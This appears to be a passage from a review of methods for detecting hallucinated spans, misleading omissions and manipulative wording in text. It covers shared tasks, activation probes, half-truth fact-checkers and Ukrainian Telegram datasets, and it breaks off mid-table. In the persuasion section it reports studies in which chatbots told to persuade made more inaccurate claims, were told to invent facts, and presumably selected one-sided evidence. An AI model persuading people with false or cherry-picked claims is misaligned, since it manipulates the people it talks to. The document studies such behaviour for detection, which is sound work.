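A reader can check some misleading wording by looking it up. If a language model writes "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1825", an encyclopedia will give the year as 1815. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, meaning fluent, plausible statements that are false or unsupported. Annotators can identify a wrong year without judging the model's intent or guessing how readers will react. They still have to decide which characters to mark, and a detector needs evidence that those characters are wrong.

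### Keeping the annotators' disagreement

*SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, a competition in which teams marked invented spans in language models' answers across 14 languages. The questions came from Wikipedia pages, so annotators could check the answers against those pages. They were asked to mark the fewest characters that needed to be changed or deleted to make the answer correct.

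The propaganda annotators had met to settle their differences. Mu-SHROOM's organisers kept the differences and gave each character a graded label, which is the share of annotators who marked it. Suppose four people read the sentence about Lovelace. Two mark "1825", one marks "in 1825" and one marks only "25". The labels are then:

- 1/4 for "in" and the space after it
- 3/4 for "18"
- 4/4 for "25"
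- 0 for everything else

The competition used two scores. The first is intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters marked in both the system's output and the gold label, divided by the number marked in either. In 2025 the gold label contained the characters that more than half of the annotators had marked, here "1825". A system that marks "25" scores 2/4, or 0.5. Its character-level F1 would be 0.67, because on a single text F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

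The second score is a rank correlation between the graded labels and the probabilities the system gives each character. A system that gives 0.9 to "25", 0.6 to "18", 0.2 to "in" and its space, and 0 to the rest would score a perfect 1, since only the order counts. A system scores higher if it is less certain where people disagreed.

Annotators often disagreed, even with an encyclopedia at hand. The 154 English texts on which Belikova and Rykov compared scoring rules come from this competition, with about 11 sets of marks per text. They found that in 22% of the pairs of annotators who both marked something, but not exactly the same characters, one person's marks lay inside the other's and had the same number of pieces, so the two differed only over how much to mark. On average, one annotator's marks had an IoU of 0.56 with the majority of the others. A detector with that score in English would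 match the majority about as well as one person does.

Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, describe a system that imitates a group of annotators. One language model proposes the invented spans, three others vote on them with probabilities, and fuzzy matching finds the phrases in the text. The system came first in Arabic and Basque, second in German, Swedish and Finnish, and third in Czech, Farsi and French.

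### The 2026 competition

The next competition to test span marking on general questions used Chinese, English, French and Italian answers about pictures. In *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the best of the 27 teams' systems reached an average IoU of 0.51 and a correlation of 0.58. When systems also had to name the type of error, such as miscounting objects or misreading a sign, the best correlation was 0.46.

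The human score of 0.56 in 2025 and the machine score of 0.51 in 2026 are not comparable, because the gold label changed. In 2026 it included every character that any annotator had marked. In the Lovelace example, that makes "in 1825" the gold span, so a system that marks only "1825" falls from a perfect score to 4/7, or 0.57. The 2025 human annotators' average IoU also falls, from 0.56 to 0.46, when each is scored against everything that any of the others had marked.

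The 2026 test set also includes 1,600 answers containing errors that people wrote deliberately. Annotators agreed more on these errors than on models' own, and these answers won't become dated when the models that wrote the others go out of use.

At least three teams entered detectors that used the answer but not the picture. Such a detector can learn which kinds of statement are often wrong, but it can't check whether a particular statement matches the picture. A detector that marks every "expert" as an appeal to authority has the same weakness.

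### Reading a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes for each token. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates, places and citations while the model is still writing.

The researchers needed thousands of labelled answers, so they used a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to label them. They first asked the model under study to write long answers to factual questions, with as many specific details as possible. Claude then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for each one, and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted the last two as invented, so a true but obscure detail could be wrongly marked as invented.

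To check the labels, a person looked up 50 of the entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Because the sample was small, the true figure could be from about 71% to 92%. The researchers also inserted 904 known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of them (81%) but flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

The probe gives each token a probability p of belonging to an invented entity:

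p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the token's list of numbers from a layer near the end of the model, w and b are learned weights, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose the model splits "1825" into "18" and "25", and the sum inside the brackets is −2 for the first and 1.5 for the second. This gives probabilities of 0.12 and 0.82. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens, so "1825" scores 0.82.

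The labelled spans often include words that aren't wrong. If Claude marks "born in 1825" when only the year is invented, "born" and "in" also count as invented, and a probe trained token by token would learn to flag them. Obeso and colleagues start with token-by-token training because it gives the probe plenty to learn from, then gradually switch to a penalty that depends only on the highest score in each span. Under that penalty, an invented span needs only one high-scoring token, such as "25", but every token in a supported span must score low.

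### Probes against measures of uncertainty

An alternative is to flag words the model was uncertain about. Obeso and colleagues tested three measures of uncertainty. Perplexity, like surprisal, is high when the model gave its chosen token a low probability. Entropy is high when the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens. Measuring semantic entropy requires generating several new answers and using software to group them by meaning. Semantic entropy is high when the meanings differ.

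The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen invented entity scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one, so guessing gives 0.5. Recall is the share of invented entities that each method finds in long factual answers when it wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. "LoRA" marks a probe trained together with small additions to the model's weights.

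| Method | Long answers, AUC | Long answers, recall | Medical answers, AUC | Trivia, AUC | Maths, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Plain probe | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes clearly outperform the other methods on long answers, including medical ones, which were not in their training data. The maths result is more surprising, since the training labels covered entities and a wrong calculation often contains none. But the maths score applies to the whole solution, so it doesn't show that the probe can locate the faulty step.

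These figures come from a much easier test than the span scores for propaganda. Claude has already marked where each entity begins and ends, so the probe only has to classify it. That is closer to the 2020 task of classifying a given phrase than to the task of finding one. The scoring also ignores false alarms on the words between entities.

A probe with an AUC of 0.90 also raises many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 entities are invented. With a recall of 0.72, the best probe finds 72 of them and wrongly flags 90 (10%) of the other 900. Only 72 of its 162 flags are right, a precision of 44%. Some of the 90 may be real errors that Claude missed, since it overlooked a fifth of the inserted ones. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for practical use. When they made a model decline to answer whenever a probe score was high, reducing errors by a worthwhile amount also removed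 about half of the correct answers.

Other experiments found that simple uncertainty can do better than a probe. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the model's confidence in its output gave a higher AUC than probes in all six models tested above 410 million parameters. The gap was 0.09 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.16 for Pythia-6.9B. The small size of these models may explain part of the conflict, and the length of the answers may matter too. On trivia questions with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Obeso and colleagues' plain probe (0.92) did slightly worse than entropy (0.94). A short answer contains little besides the fact, so uncertainty about the next word is mostly uncertainty about the fact. In a long answer, some of the uncertainty may also be about how to phrase a sentence.

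The same 2026 experiments tested whether the pattern that a probe detects causes the error. Pushing the activations along that pattern corrected none of the errors in any of the seven models. A probe may therefore be useful for flagging errors without showing how they arose.

### Probes on another model's text

Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five models and ran each probe on the other models' answers. AUC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on answers from the model the probe was trained on. Someone without access to the model that wrote a text can therefore run the text through an open model and read the probe's scores there, though this takes extra computation.

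Bigger models made better detectors, but their own answers were harder to check. The researchers suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to recognise that an obscure fact is correct. If so, the probe partly detects whether a name or date fits what the reading model learned in training, and even a good probe on a 2025 model would have trouble with events of 2026.

Later work also uses an outside reader. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) uses one model's activations to mark spans in another model's text, predicting where each span starts and continues, much like the "begin" and "inside" labels. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes probes for answers about images. The probes share information between neighbouring tokens and multiply each token's score by an estimate of whether the answer contains any error, as the 2019 propaganda model did with its sentence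 score.

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that probes score lower when marking single tokens than when judging a whole answer. Most of the evidence is in English, according to *CrossHallu* (2026), which sets out to test transfer between English and Arabic.

### Checking the answer against a source

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they fetch documents and have a model answer from them. A detector can compare the answer with those documents. *SOPO* (2026) defines the task as marking every span that the documents contradict or don't support.

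Whether the source document supports a span is a different question from whether the span is true. If the document wrongly gives Lovelace's birth year as 1825, "1825" is false but supported. If the document doesn't mention her birth, the correct year, 1815, is unsupported, and the detector should mark it. Some datasets, such as RAGTruth, which contains models' answers with marked errors, use different labels for statements that conflict with the source and statements that have no basis in it.

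The simplest approach gives a model the source and the answer, and prompts or trains it to identify the unsupported phrases. Two methods from 2026 compare the texts more directly. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) presents one that hides a phrase in the answer, tries to recover it from the source, and marks it if it can't do so with confidence. Unlike a probe, this method also returns the closest passage in the source, so a reader who sees "1825" highlighted could go straight to the sentence that gives 1815.

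*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) runs a model on the answer twice, with and without the documents, and compares its activations for each token. If a token depends on the documents, its activations should change when they are missing. But after "Ada", a model predicts "Lovelace" with or without an article about her, so a simple comparison might mark the surname as unsupported. CORTEX therefore also tracks the information that earlier tokens took from the documents. Finally, it smooths the marks across neighboring tokens, because invented tokens tend to come in runs. Furumai and colleagues report better token-level detection with three models on two sets of answers.

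*Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) extends span marking to code and to the output of software tools. Tool output can serve as a source, just as a document can.

### What each method needs to find the wrong year

In "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1825", a detector should mark "1825", or just "25" if it works with tokens and the model splits the number into "18" and "25". It should leave "London" unmarked because that is correct. The methods need quite different evidence to mark the right words.

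| Method | Evidence | When it marks "1825" | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person or model with web search | pages about Lovelace | a page gives 1815 | the search finds nothing, or a wrong page |
| Uncertainty | the writing model's probabilities, or several fresh answers | the model wavers between years | the model is confidently wrong |
| Probe | a model's activations and labelled training examples | the activations resemble those for invented dates | the reading model lacks the relevant knowledge |
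| Source check | the supplied document | the document gives 1815 or no year | the document also says 1825 |

Only the first and last methods can show a reader the correct year. The other two take less work on long texts because a program can run them as the words appear, although semantic entropy requires the model to generate extra answers. A sensible combination would use a probe to choose which details to look up.

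### How firm the labels are

People who disagree about whether a date such as 1825 is correct can check a biography, but they have no comparable source for deciding whether "regime" is loaded, and discussion may only show who is more persuasive. Researchers can also make reliable tests for invented facts. If they change 1815 to 1825 in a correct passage, they know in advance what should be marked. For the rewritten texts in Persuaficial, the overall strength of persuasion was known, but nobody knew which words made them persuasive.

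Annotators who agree that a fact is invented can still disagree about which words to mark, as the human IoU of 0.56 shows. The label is also much less certain when no single word is false.

The sentence "Lovelace designed the Analytical Engine, and Babbage published notes on it" swaps the two people's roles, though both people and the machine are real. Obeso and colleagues name such wrong links between real entities as the main limit of their approach, because there is no invented entity to find. Their labelling model sometimes marked a whole clause instead.

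Graded labels can hide this kind of error when annotators mark different words. Suppose one annotator marks "Lovelace" and "Babbage", another marks "designed" and "published notes on", and a third marks "Analytical Engine". All three know the sentence is wrong, but each marked character has a label of only 1/3. The gold label is therefore empty under the 2025 majority rule, and a system that marks any of these words scores zero. The 2026 rule avoids this, but a system must then mark all of the words to get a perfect score.

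Other claims can't be checked against any source. A model may write that Lovelace disliked a dinner guest, or give the birth year of someone never mentioned in print. Obeso and colleagues treat missing evidence as a sign of invention in their labels, which makes sense for a suspicious citation but less so for a private detail. Some datasets described by Belikova and Rykov have a separate label for unverifiable statements. Others include opinions among the errors, which raises the same problems as detecting loaded language, because a web search can't establish whether Lovelace was a "visionary".

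A true statement can also be irrelevant. If someone asks what Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine and the model adds that she was born in the same year as the Battle of Waterloo, a fact-checker has no reason to mark the addition. But FELM and DiaHalu, two collections of models' errors, count irrelevance as a type of error, so the same sentence can be marked as an error in one dataset and not in another. Detectors trained on false names and dates will miss both irrelevant facts and true statements that mislead.

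## Texts that mislead without any misleading word

A text can leave readers with a false belief even if every sentence is true and neutrally worded. Take this news item about an imaginary town:

> Ashby introduced a 3% sales tax in January 2024. By the end of December, 14 shops in the town centre had closed. The council will vote in May on whether to keep the tax.

Even if all of this is accurate, the item leaves out that 15 shops closed in 2023, before the tax, and that 16 new ones opened in 2024. Closures fell slightly and the town centre gained shops, but many readers of the item would conclude that the tax is driving shops out of business.

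### What each detector would mark

A detector trained on loaded language would find nothing. "Closed" is a negative word, but it is also the plain word for what happened, so marking it would be a false alarm. A classifier trained on Wikipedia edits has to pick a word from every sentence and might well pick "closed", but replacing it with another word would not correct the reader's belief.

Causal oversimplification is the closest match among the propaganda techniques, but the item never states a cause. Card stacking would fit, but the 2019 corpus contains no examples of it for training detectors. A detector that classifies the whole text would probably label it "not propaganda", and its attention weights would only highlight the words behind that label.

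Methods for finding invented facts also fail. A probe might flag "14" because the figure is obscure, but the figure is right. A source check would find support for every sentence in the council's records and pass the item, even if the same records listed the closures of 2023.

A capable language model might flag the lack of a figure for earlier years. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but the text alone can't confirm that the item is misleading. The same item, word for word, could describe a second town where only one shop had closed the year before. The tax would be a much more plausible cause there. A detector that has only the text, and no other information about the towns, must treat both items alike, however much data it was trained on, although one is far more misleading than the other.

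### The step that readers add

The conclusion about Ashby's tax is what the philosopher Paul Grice called an implicature, a meaning that readers infer beyond what the text states. Readers normally assume that a writer mentions facts because they are relevant and doesn't leave out an important one. If the closures come straight after the tax, readers presume the two are connected.

A writer can cancel an implicature without contradicting anything. "By the end of December, 14 shops had closed, one fewer than in 2023" is consistent with the original item, but most readers would no longer blame the tax. So the false belief depends as much on the missing comparison as on the words in the text.

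An annotator could mark the first two sentences as the source of the inference, but that would not identify the problem. Changing or deleting a few words can correct an invented fact, but deleting the closures from the Ashby item would remove a true and relevant fact. The item needs another sentence, which could go in several places. For omissions, Kasner and colleagues recommend combining span annotation with other evaluation methods.

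*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives an example from a conservative German newspaper, which reported a poll in which "only half" of respondents considered the programmes of the public broadcaster ARD politically balanced, while 22% thought they leaned left. The newspaper left out the 19% who considered ARD conservative. The published figures add up to about 72%, so a careful reader could tell that something was missing, but not what. A word-level detector might mark "only", but removing that word would make the sentence more neutral without correcting the false impression.

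### Chatbots that persuade with facts

Experiments with chatbots suggest that emotional wording does not account for most of the persuasion, which makes omissions matter more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation in which a model tried to persuade them of an assigned position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion afterwards between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

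Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinion by 8.3 points. The most effective instruction, to focus on facts and evidence, moved it by 10.6. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, did worse than the basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, which draws on the listener's experiences.

The researchers also counted the claims that a fact-checker could test. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The average correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its uncertainty interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, and the instructions may have changed more than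 the number of claims.

More facts also meant more errors. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 466,769 claims, and on a sample its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The most persuasive models were less accurate when told to use facts:

| Model | Accurate claims, told to use facts | Accurate claims, other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
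| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The false claims may be a by-product rather than the cause of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to make up facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This is weak evidence, though, because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

Nobody ran a word-level detector on these conversations, but one trained on emotional wording would have little to mark in a list of waiting times and budget figures. Its count of marked words could even fall as the persuasion became stronger. A fact-checker would do better but still leave most of the text unmarked. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions makes about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% are inaccurate,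 leaving about 15 accurate ones. A model told to argue for one side will presumably select facts that favour it, and rating each claim separately can't reveal what the model left out.

Dense facts are not a sign of manipulation, since an honest and well-informed person would also offer them. Persuasion also depends on more than wording. GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved it 52% more. These models date from May 2025 or earlier, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now persuades better than skilled people do.

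### True stories with a large audience

The total effect of a text also depends on how many people see it. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, compared posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged stories that also encouraged doubts about COVID-19 vaccines. In simplified form, their measure is

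impact = number of views × average change in vaccination intentions per view

They estimated the second factor from experiments with 18,725 people. Crowdsourced ratings and machine learning then extended the estimates to 13,206 vaccine-related links.

Flagged posts did more harm per view, but few people saw them. The unflagged sceptical stories had 46 times the overall impact of the flagged posts, according to *Reexamining Misinformation*, Penn Engineering's account of the research. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen vaccine-sceptical content.

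A *Chicago Tribune* story had the headline "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", followed by the news that health officials were investigating why. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, reports that more than 50 million Facebook users saw it. The story had over six times as many views as all the flagged posts combined, so those posts would have needed more than six times its effect per view to match its total effect.

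The headline is factual and uses the ordinary word "died", but it invites readers to infer that the vaccine killed the doctor and could kill them too. To judge that risk, they would need to know how many people had received the vaccine and how many of them would have died in the same period anyway. A story can imply that vaccines endanger health without using loaded words, and VaccineNation, a website about vaccination, reports that how strongly a story implied this was the best predictor of its effect.

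The factor of 46 is an imperfect measure of the effect of true but misleading posts. Some unflagged posts may be false, because fact-checkers can't review everything. Facebook also showed flagged posts to fewer people, so flagging may have kept their audience small. And the experiments measured whether people intended to get vaccinated, not whether they did. Even so, a platform that ranked posts for review by the number of words a detector marked would probably put the *Tribune* story near the bottom.

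### Retrieving what is missing

A detector does not have to work from the text alone. It can search for facts the text leaves out and test whether they change the reader's conclusion. Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, built a system called TRACER that does this for half-truths, which they define as accurate claims that omit critical context. On the Ashby item, it would work roughly like this:

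1. Sort the available evidence into facts that the item includes and facts that it omits. The omitted ones might be the 15 closures in 2023, the 16 openings in 2024 and the repainting of the town hall.
2. Infer the conclusion that the item invites, which is that the tax is driving shops out of business.
3. List what must be true for that conclusion to hold, for example that closures rose after the tax began.
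4. Ask whether the conclusion would survive if that assumption were false. It would not, so look for omitted facts that support or contradict the assumption. The 2023 figure contradicts it, while the town hall has no bearing on it.
5. Reconsider the verdict in light of those facts, and change "true" to "half-true" if they undermine the conclusion.

In a real case, a politician claimed that utility bills were higher "under the Obama economy". An ordinary fact-checking system rated this true. TRACER inferred that the politician was blaming Obama's policies, found that electricity prices had risen faster under George W. Bush, and changed the verdict to half-true.

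Tang and colleagues tested TRACER on political claims rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, RADAR, which uses a debate instead of TRACER's method. One copy of a language model makes the best case for the claim, another looks for missing context, and a third gives the verdict after at most three rounds. The table shows F1 for the half-true claims. FIRE is an earlier system that alternates between searching and checking.

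| System | Source of the evidence | F1, half-true |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "half-true" | none | 0.337 |
| HiSS, a step-by-step fact-checker | supplied | 0.444 |
| HiSS with TRACER | supplied | 0.605 |
| RADAR | supplied | 0.611 |
| RADAR | search | 0.565 |
| RADAR without the debate | search | 0.415 |
| FIRE | search | 0.341 |

TRACER raised the share of half-true claims that HiSS found from 38% to 67%, with no loss of precision. But the supplied evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles, so a journalist had already found the missing facts. RADAR was also tested with search results, which is more realistic, and its score fell by only 0.046, though it searched a prepared collection of 41,952 documents. On AVeriTeC, a set of claims with evidence from the open web, RADAR's F1 was only 0.238 for the class that includes cherry-picking. That class also covers claims with conflicting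 evidence, so the low score may partly reflect a different definition.

The PolitiFact labels are also an imperfect guide to omission. PolitiFact's "Mostly False" rating, as quoted in *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), covers statements that contain some truth but ignore critical facts. The benchmark counts these as false, so some serious omissions are not among its half-truths. When HiSS was used with TRACER, 45% of the claims it called half-true had a different label. Only 93 of the 2,000 test claims are rated true, but ordinary news has a much larger share of complete and accurate statements. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often a system would wrongly flag such statements in ordinary news.

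### Comparing news reports of the same event

Other outlets' reports are an obvious place to look for facts missing from a news article. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) describes a system that groups articles by event and looks for important statements that one outlet left out. The system makes mistakes if it puts an article in the wrong group or fails to recognise a reworded statement.

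Two later systems use other reports to classify posts as real news or misinformation. OmiGraph, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, introduced, asks a language model why a post might have left out information found in related articles. Li, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Causal Void*, have the model write down the missing fact itself, in a short phrase. That output would be more useful to a reader than a highlight, because it could appear beside the text as a correction. The scores are macro-averaged F1 on the same English and Chinese collections:

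| System | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, reading only the post | 0.711 | 0.785 |
| BERT with OmiGraph | 0.753 | 0.841 |
| Latent Causal Void | 0.786 | 0.887 |
| Latent Causal Void without other articles | 0.742 | 0.844 |

Other articles clearly help, but most of the score comes from the post itself. The labels record whether a post is misinformation, not whether it omits anything, so a higher score does not show that a system found the right omission. One of OmiGraph's showcase examples accuses Chicago officials of protecting "criminal aliens who prey on" residents, which an ordinary detector of loaded language should catch. The English posts average about 1.4 sentences, and a text that short leaves out almost everything about an event. Latent Causal Void reports an English accuracy of 0.808, which doesn't fit its own F1 scores, since they imply about 0.787.

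In another test of OmiGraph, Wang and colleagues replaced the real news articles with context that a language model had made up from the post alone. OmiGraph still scored 0.742 in English and kept nearly three-quarters of its improvement over BERT. This casts more doubt on what these systems detect, because OmiGraph may partly be learning which kinds of post tend to leave things out.

Honest journalists also leave out information. When a language model classified omissions in 1,000 posts, the results suggested that misinformation more often omits comparative figures and other people's viewpoints, while real news more often simplifies complex issues. These differences in frequency can't establish whether a particular post is misleading. Someone still has to judge whether a missing fact matters, which depends on what readers will conclude. People may disagree about this as much as they do about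 loaded words.

Retrieval can also introduce errors. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models true statements about the wrong place, time or person. The models then gave a wrong answer that the statement seemed to support on 29.3% of the questions they had answered correctly without help. Adding the right passage almost eliminated the effect. A detector checking the Ashby item might find the closures in a neighbouring town and draw the wrong comparison. Ashby's own figure for 2023 would probably prevent that mistake, but only if someone had published it and the search found it.

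## Monitoring Ukrainian Telegram channels: accuracy, false alarms and human review

Searching for missing facts takes time, so someone who monitors thousands of social media posts a day needs a faster way to choose which ones to read closely. A detector that marks manipulative words could help. In 2025, teams of researchers competed to build such detectors for Telegram, a messaging app whose public channels broadcast posts to subscribers. *Hidden Persuasion* (Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych, 2025) reports that Telegram became the main source of information for 44% of Ukrainians during the Russian invasion.

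*The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi, 2025) reports the results of a competition that was part of a workshop on Ukrainian language processing. Of 51 registered teams, 22 submitted systems. Teams could name the manipulation techniques in each post, mark the manipulative words regardless of technique, or both. The best F1 was 0.49 for naming techniques and 0.64 for marking words.

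### The posts and their labels

The 9,557 posts come from Ukrainian news and political blog channels. About 55% are in Ukrainian and the rest in Russian. Media experts labelled them for Texty.org.ua, a Ukrainian data journalism site. They looked for ten rhetorical or stylistic techniques used to influence readers without clear factual support.

Texty.org.ua based its list of techniques on earlier Ukrainian research into Russian propaganda and on a discussion with journalists, editors and media analysts. The group also had to decide which kinds of manipulation might be acceptable during the active phase of the war. Kyslyi and colleagues don't explain how that decision affected the labels, so an unmarked phrase is not necessarily neutral.

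The experts judged 68% of the posts to be manipulative: 62% of those in Ukrainian and 76% of those in Russian. A detector could therefore score slightly better by flagging Russian posts more often, without recognising any technique.

Kyslyi and colleagues give no figure for agreement between the experts. The winning team had three experts relabel a small sample, and they disagreed often enough to show that some definitions overlapped and some labels were ambiguous. In *Using LLMs for Pre-Annotation of Emotional Manipulation Techniques*, a similar project in Lithuanian, Butkienė, Šukys and colleagues (2026) had four experts mark 14 techniques in 1,000 online comments. Before any discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59, which they call moderate. Agreement on the Ukrainian data may be similar.

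### The winning systems

A team called GA won both parts of the competition with systems based on Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024. Bazdyrev, Bashtovyi and colleagues (2025) describe the systems in *Transforming Causal LLM into MLM Encoder for Detecting Social Media Manipulation*.

To identify techniques, the team trained Gemma to estimate the probability that each post used each one. A technique counted as present if its probability reached a cut-off. The usual cut-off of 0.5 can work badly for rare techniques, so the team set each technique's cut-off to the average of two values. One gave the best F1 on posts held out from training, and the other made the system report the technique as often as the experts had. A single model scored 0.481 with these cut-offs, compared with 0.457 using a method by Lipton and colleagues. Averaging several models raised the score to 0.494.

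Gemma normally processes text from left to right, so the numbers it computes for a word depend only on the words before it. This makes it harder to decide which words to mark, because "they sold us" could continue with "tickets" or with "out to the enemy". Bazdyrev and colleagues removed the restriction and trained the model to use the words on both sides by having it fill in hidden words in Ukrainian and Russian news. They then fine-tuned it on the experts' marks. The change to the model raised F1 from 0.611 to 0.640.

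A much smaller multilingual encoder, mDeBERTa, scored 0.612. The teams in second and third place also used an encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, and scored 0.605 and 0.600. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (*Framing the Language*, 2025) came fourth with 0.591. They generated 50,000 synthetic examples to enlarge the training data.

Prompting worked less well than training. GPT-4o scored 0.32 at naming techniques when given only instructions, and 0.36 when Bazdyrev and colleagues asked it to reason step by step. Butkienė and colleagues found that better prompts made the models' output on the Lithuanian comments more consistent, but still judged the output unsatisfactory for automatic pre-annotation.

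### Scores for each technique

Akhynko and colleagues, who came second at naming techniques, published their system's F1 for each technique. The last column shows the F1 of a program that always answers "yes", calculated from the number of test posts with the technique.

| Technique | Posts, out of 5,735 | F1 | F1, always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 2,959 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Glittering generalities (vague words of praise) | 723 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
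| Euphoria | 695 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Fear, uncertainty and doubt | 576 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Cherry-picking | 768 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Appeal to fear | 449 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Cliché | 695 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Whataboutism | 235 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Straw man | 207 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Bandwagon | 236 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Loaded language has the highest score, but it also appears in more than half of the posts, so a detector that always answered "yes" would score within 0.10 of the system. The system is much more impressive at recognising glittering generalities.

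The result for cherry-picking is surprising because a post doesn't contain the facts that its writer left out. The system may have learned which subjects and phrases often appear in posts with that label. If so, it would do worse when the news shifts to other subjects.

### What a score of 0.64 measures

The score for marking words pools the characters of all posts, regardless of technique. Rahman and Rahman (2025), in *Detecting Manipulation in Ukrainian Telegram*, give the counts for their second-placed system. It marked 533,697 characters correctly and 416,598 wrongly, and it missed 287,237, which gives a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.65.

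These counts also show that the experts marked about 24% of the text. A program that marked every character would have a precision of 0.24 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.39. Bazdyrev and colleagues list a score of 0.389 for a method without machine learning. They don't describe the method, but it was probably this one. The winning score of 0.64 is a clear improvement on 0.39, though less impressive than it would be if the baseline were zero. Some older neural networks that Rahman and Rahman tried found over 80% of the manipulative text but scored only 0.40 to 0.43, little better than marking everything.

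Rahman and Rahman report that the most common errors were at the edges of spans. Their system often marked neutral words next to a manipulative phrase, split one span into pieces, or merged two. In one post, the experts had marked characters 0 to 74 and 76 to 100, and the system marked 0 to 101. Precision is 98/101 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.98. Errors this small can't explain an overall score of 0.60. Most of the loss probably comes from phrases that the system missed completely or should not have marked at all.

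Bazdyrev and colleagues tried to prevent false marks in harmless posts by classifying each post first and marking words only in those classified as manipulative. This removed some false marks, but when the classifier mistook a manipulative post for a harmless one, the system missed every manipulative phrase in it, and overall F1 fell.

The score of 0.64 can't be compared with scores that also require the right technique, because this competition gives full credit for marking the right words even if the detector would give them the wrong technique. The six prompted models tested on the older propaganda corpus lost at least 60% of their F1 when the technique also had to match. The fine-tuned models for Arabic and English scored 0.42 and 0.26 under that stricter rule, so they may be no worse than GA's.

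Multiplying 0.64 by 0.49 would not give a combined score either, because the naming score applies to whole posts. A system can correctly report that a post contains a straw man but base this on the wrong sentence.

The best score for finding spans in the 2020 competition, 0.52, is a closer comparison because it also didn't depend on naming the right technique. But that competition averaged its scores by span, and a smaller share of the text in its articles was marked. In the 2019 version of the corpus, marking everything would score at most about 0.25 under the Telegram rule.

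### Related texts in other Slavic languages

The organisers split the posts so that each technique was equally common in the training and test sets. They did not split them by channel or date, so a system could train on one post about an event and be tested on another from the same channel. Kyslyi and colleagues recommend testing on later posts from different channels, which would be closer to real monitoring and probably harder.

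Classifiers can perform much worse on new material. Rahman and Rahman cite one that identified how news stories frame an issue. Its F1 was 67.5% on its original kind of data and 33.5% on Russian media coverage of the war.

*A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) offers a less direct test. The corpus has 7,412 marked spans in 222 documents, made up of parliamentary debates in Bulgarian and Polish and Telegram posts in Russian. The researchers trained new classifiers on it for each language, so the results show whether similar methods work on related text, not whether the UNLP systems would. The classifiers identified the techniques in individual sentences. The table gives F1 for some of the 25 techniques, with the number of test sentences in brackets.

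| Technique | Bulgarian | Polish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
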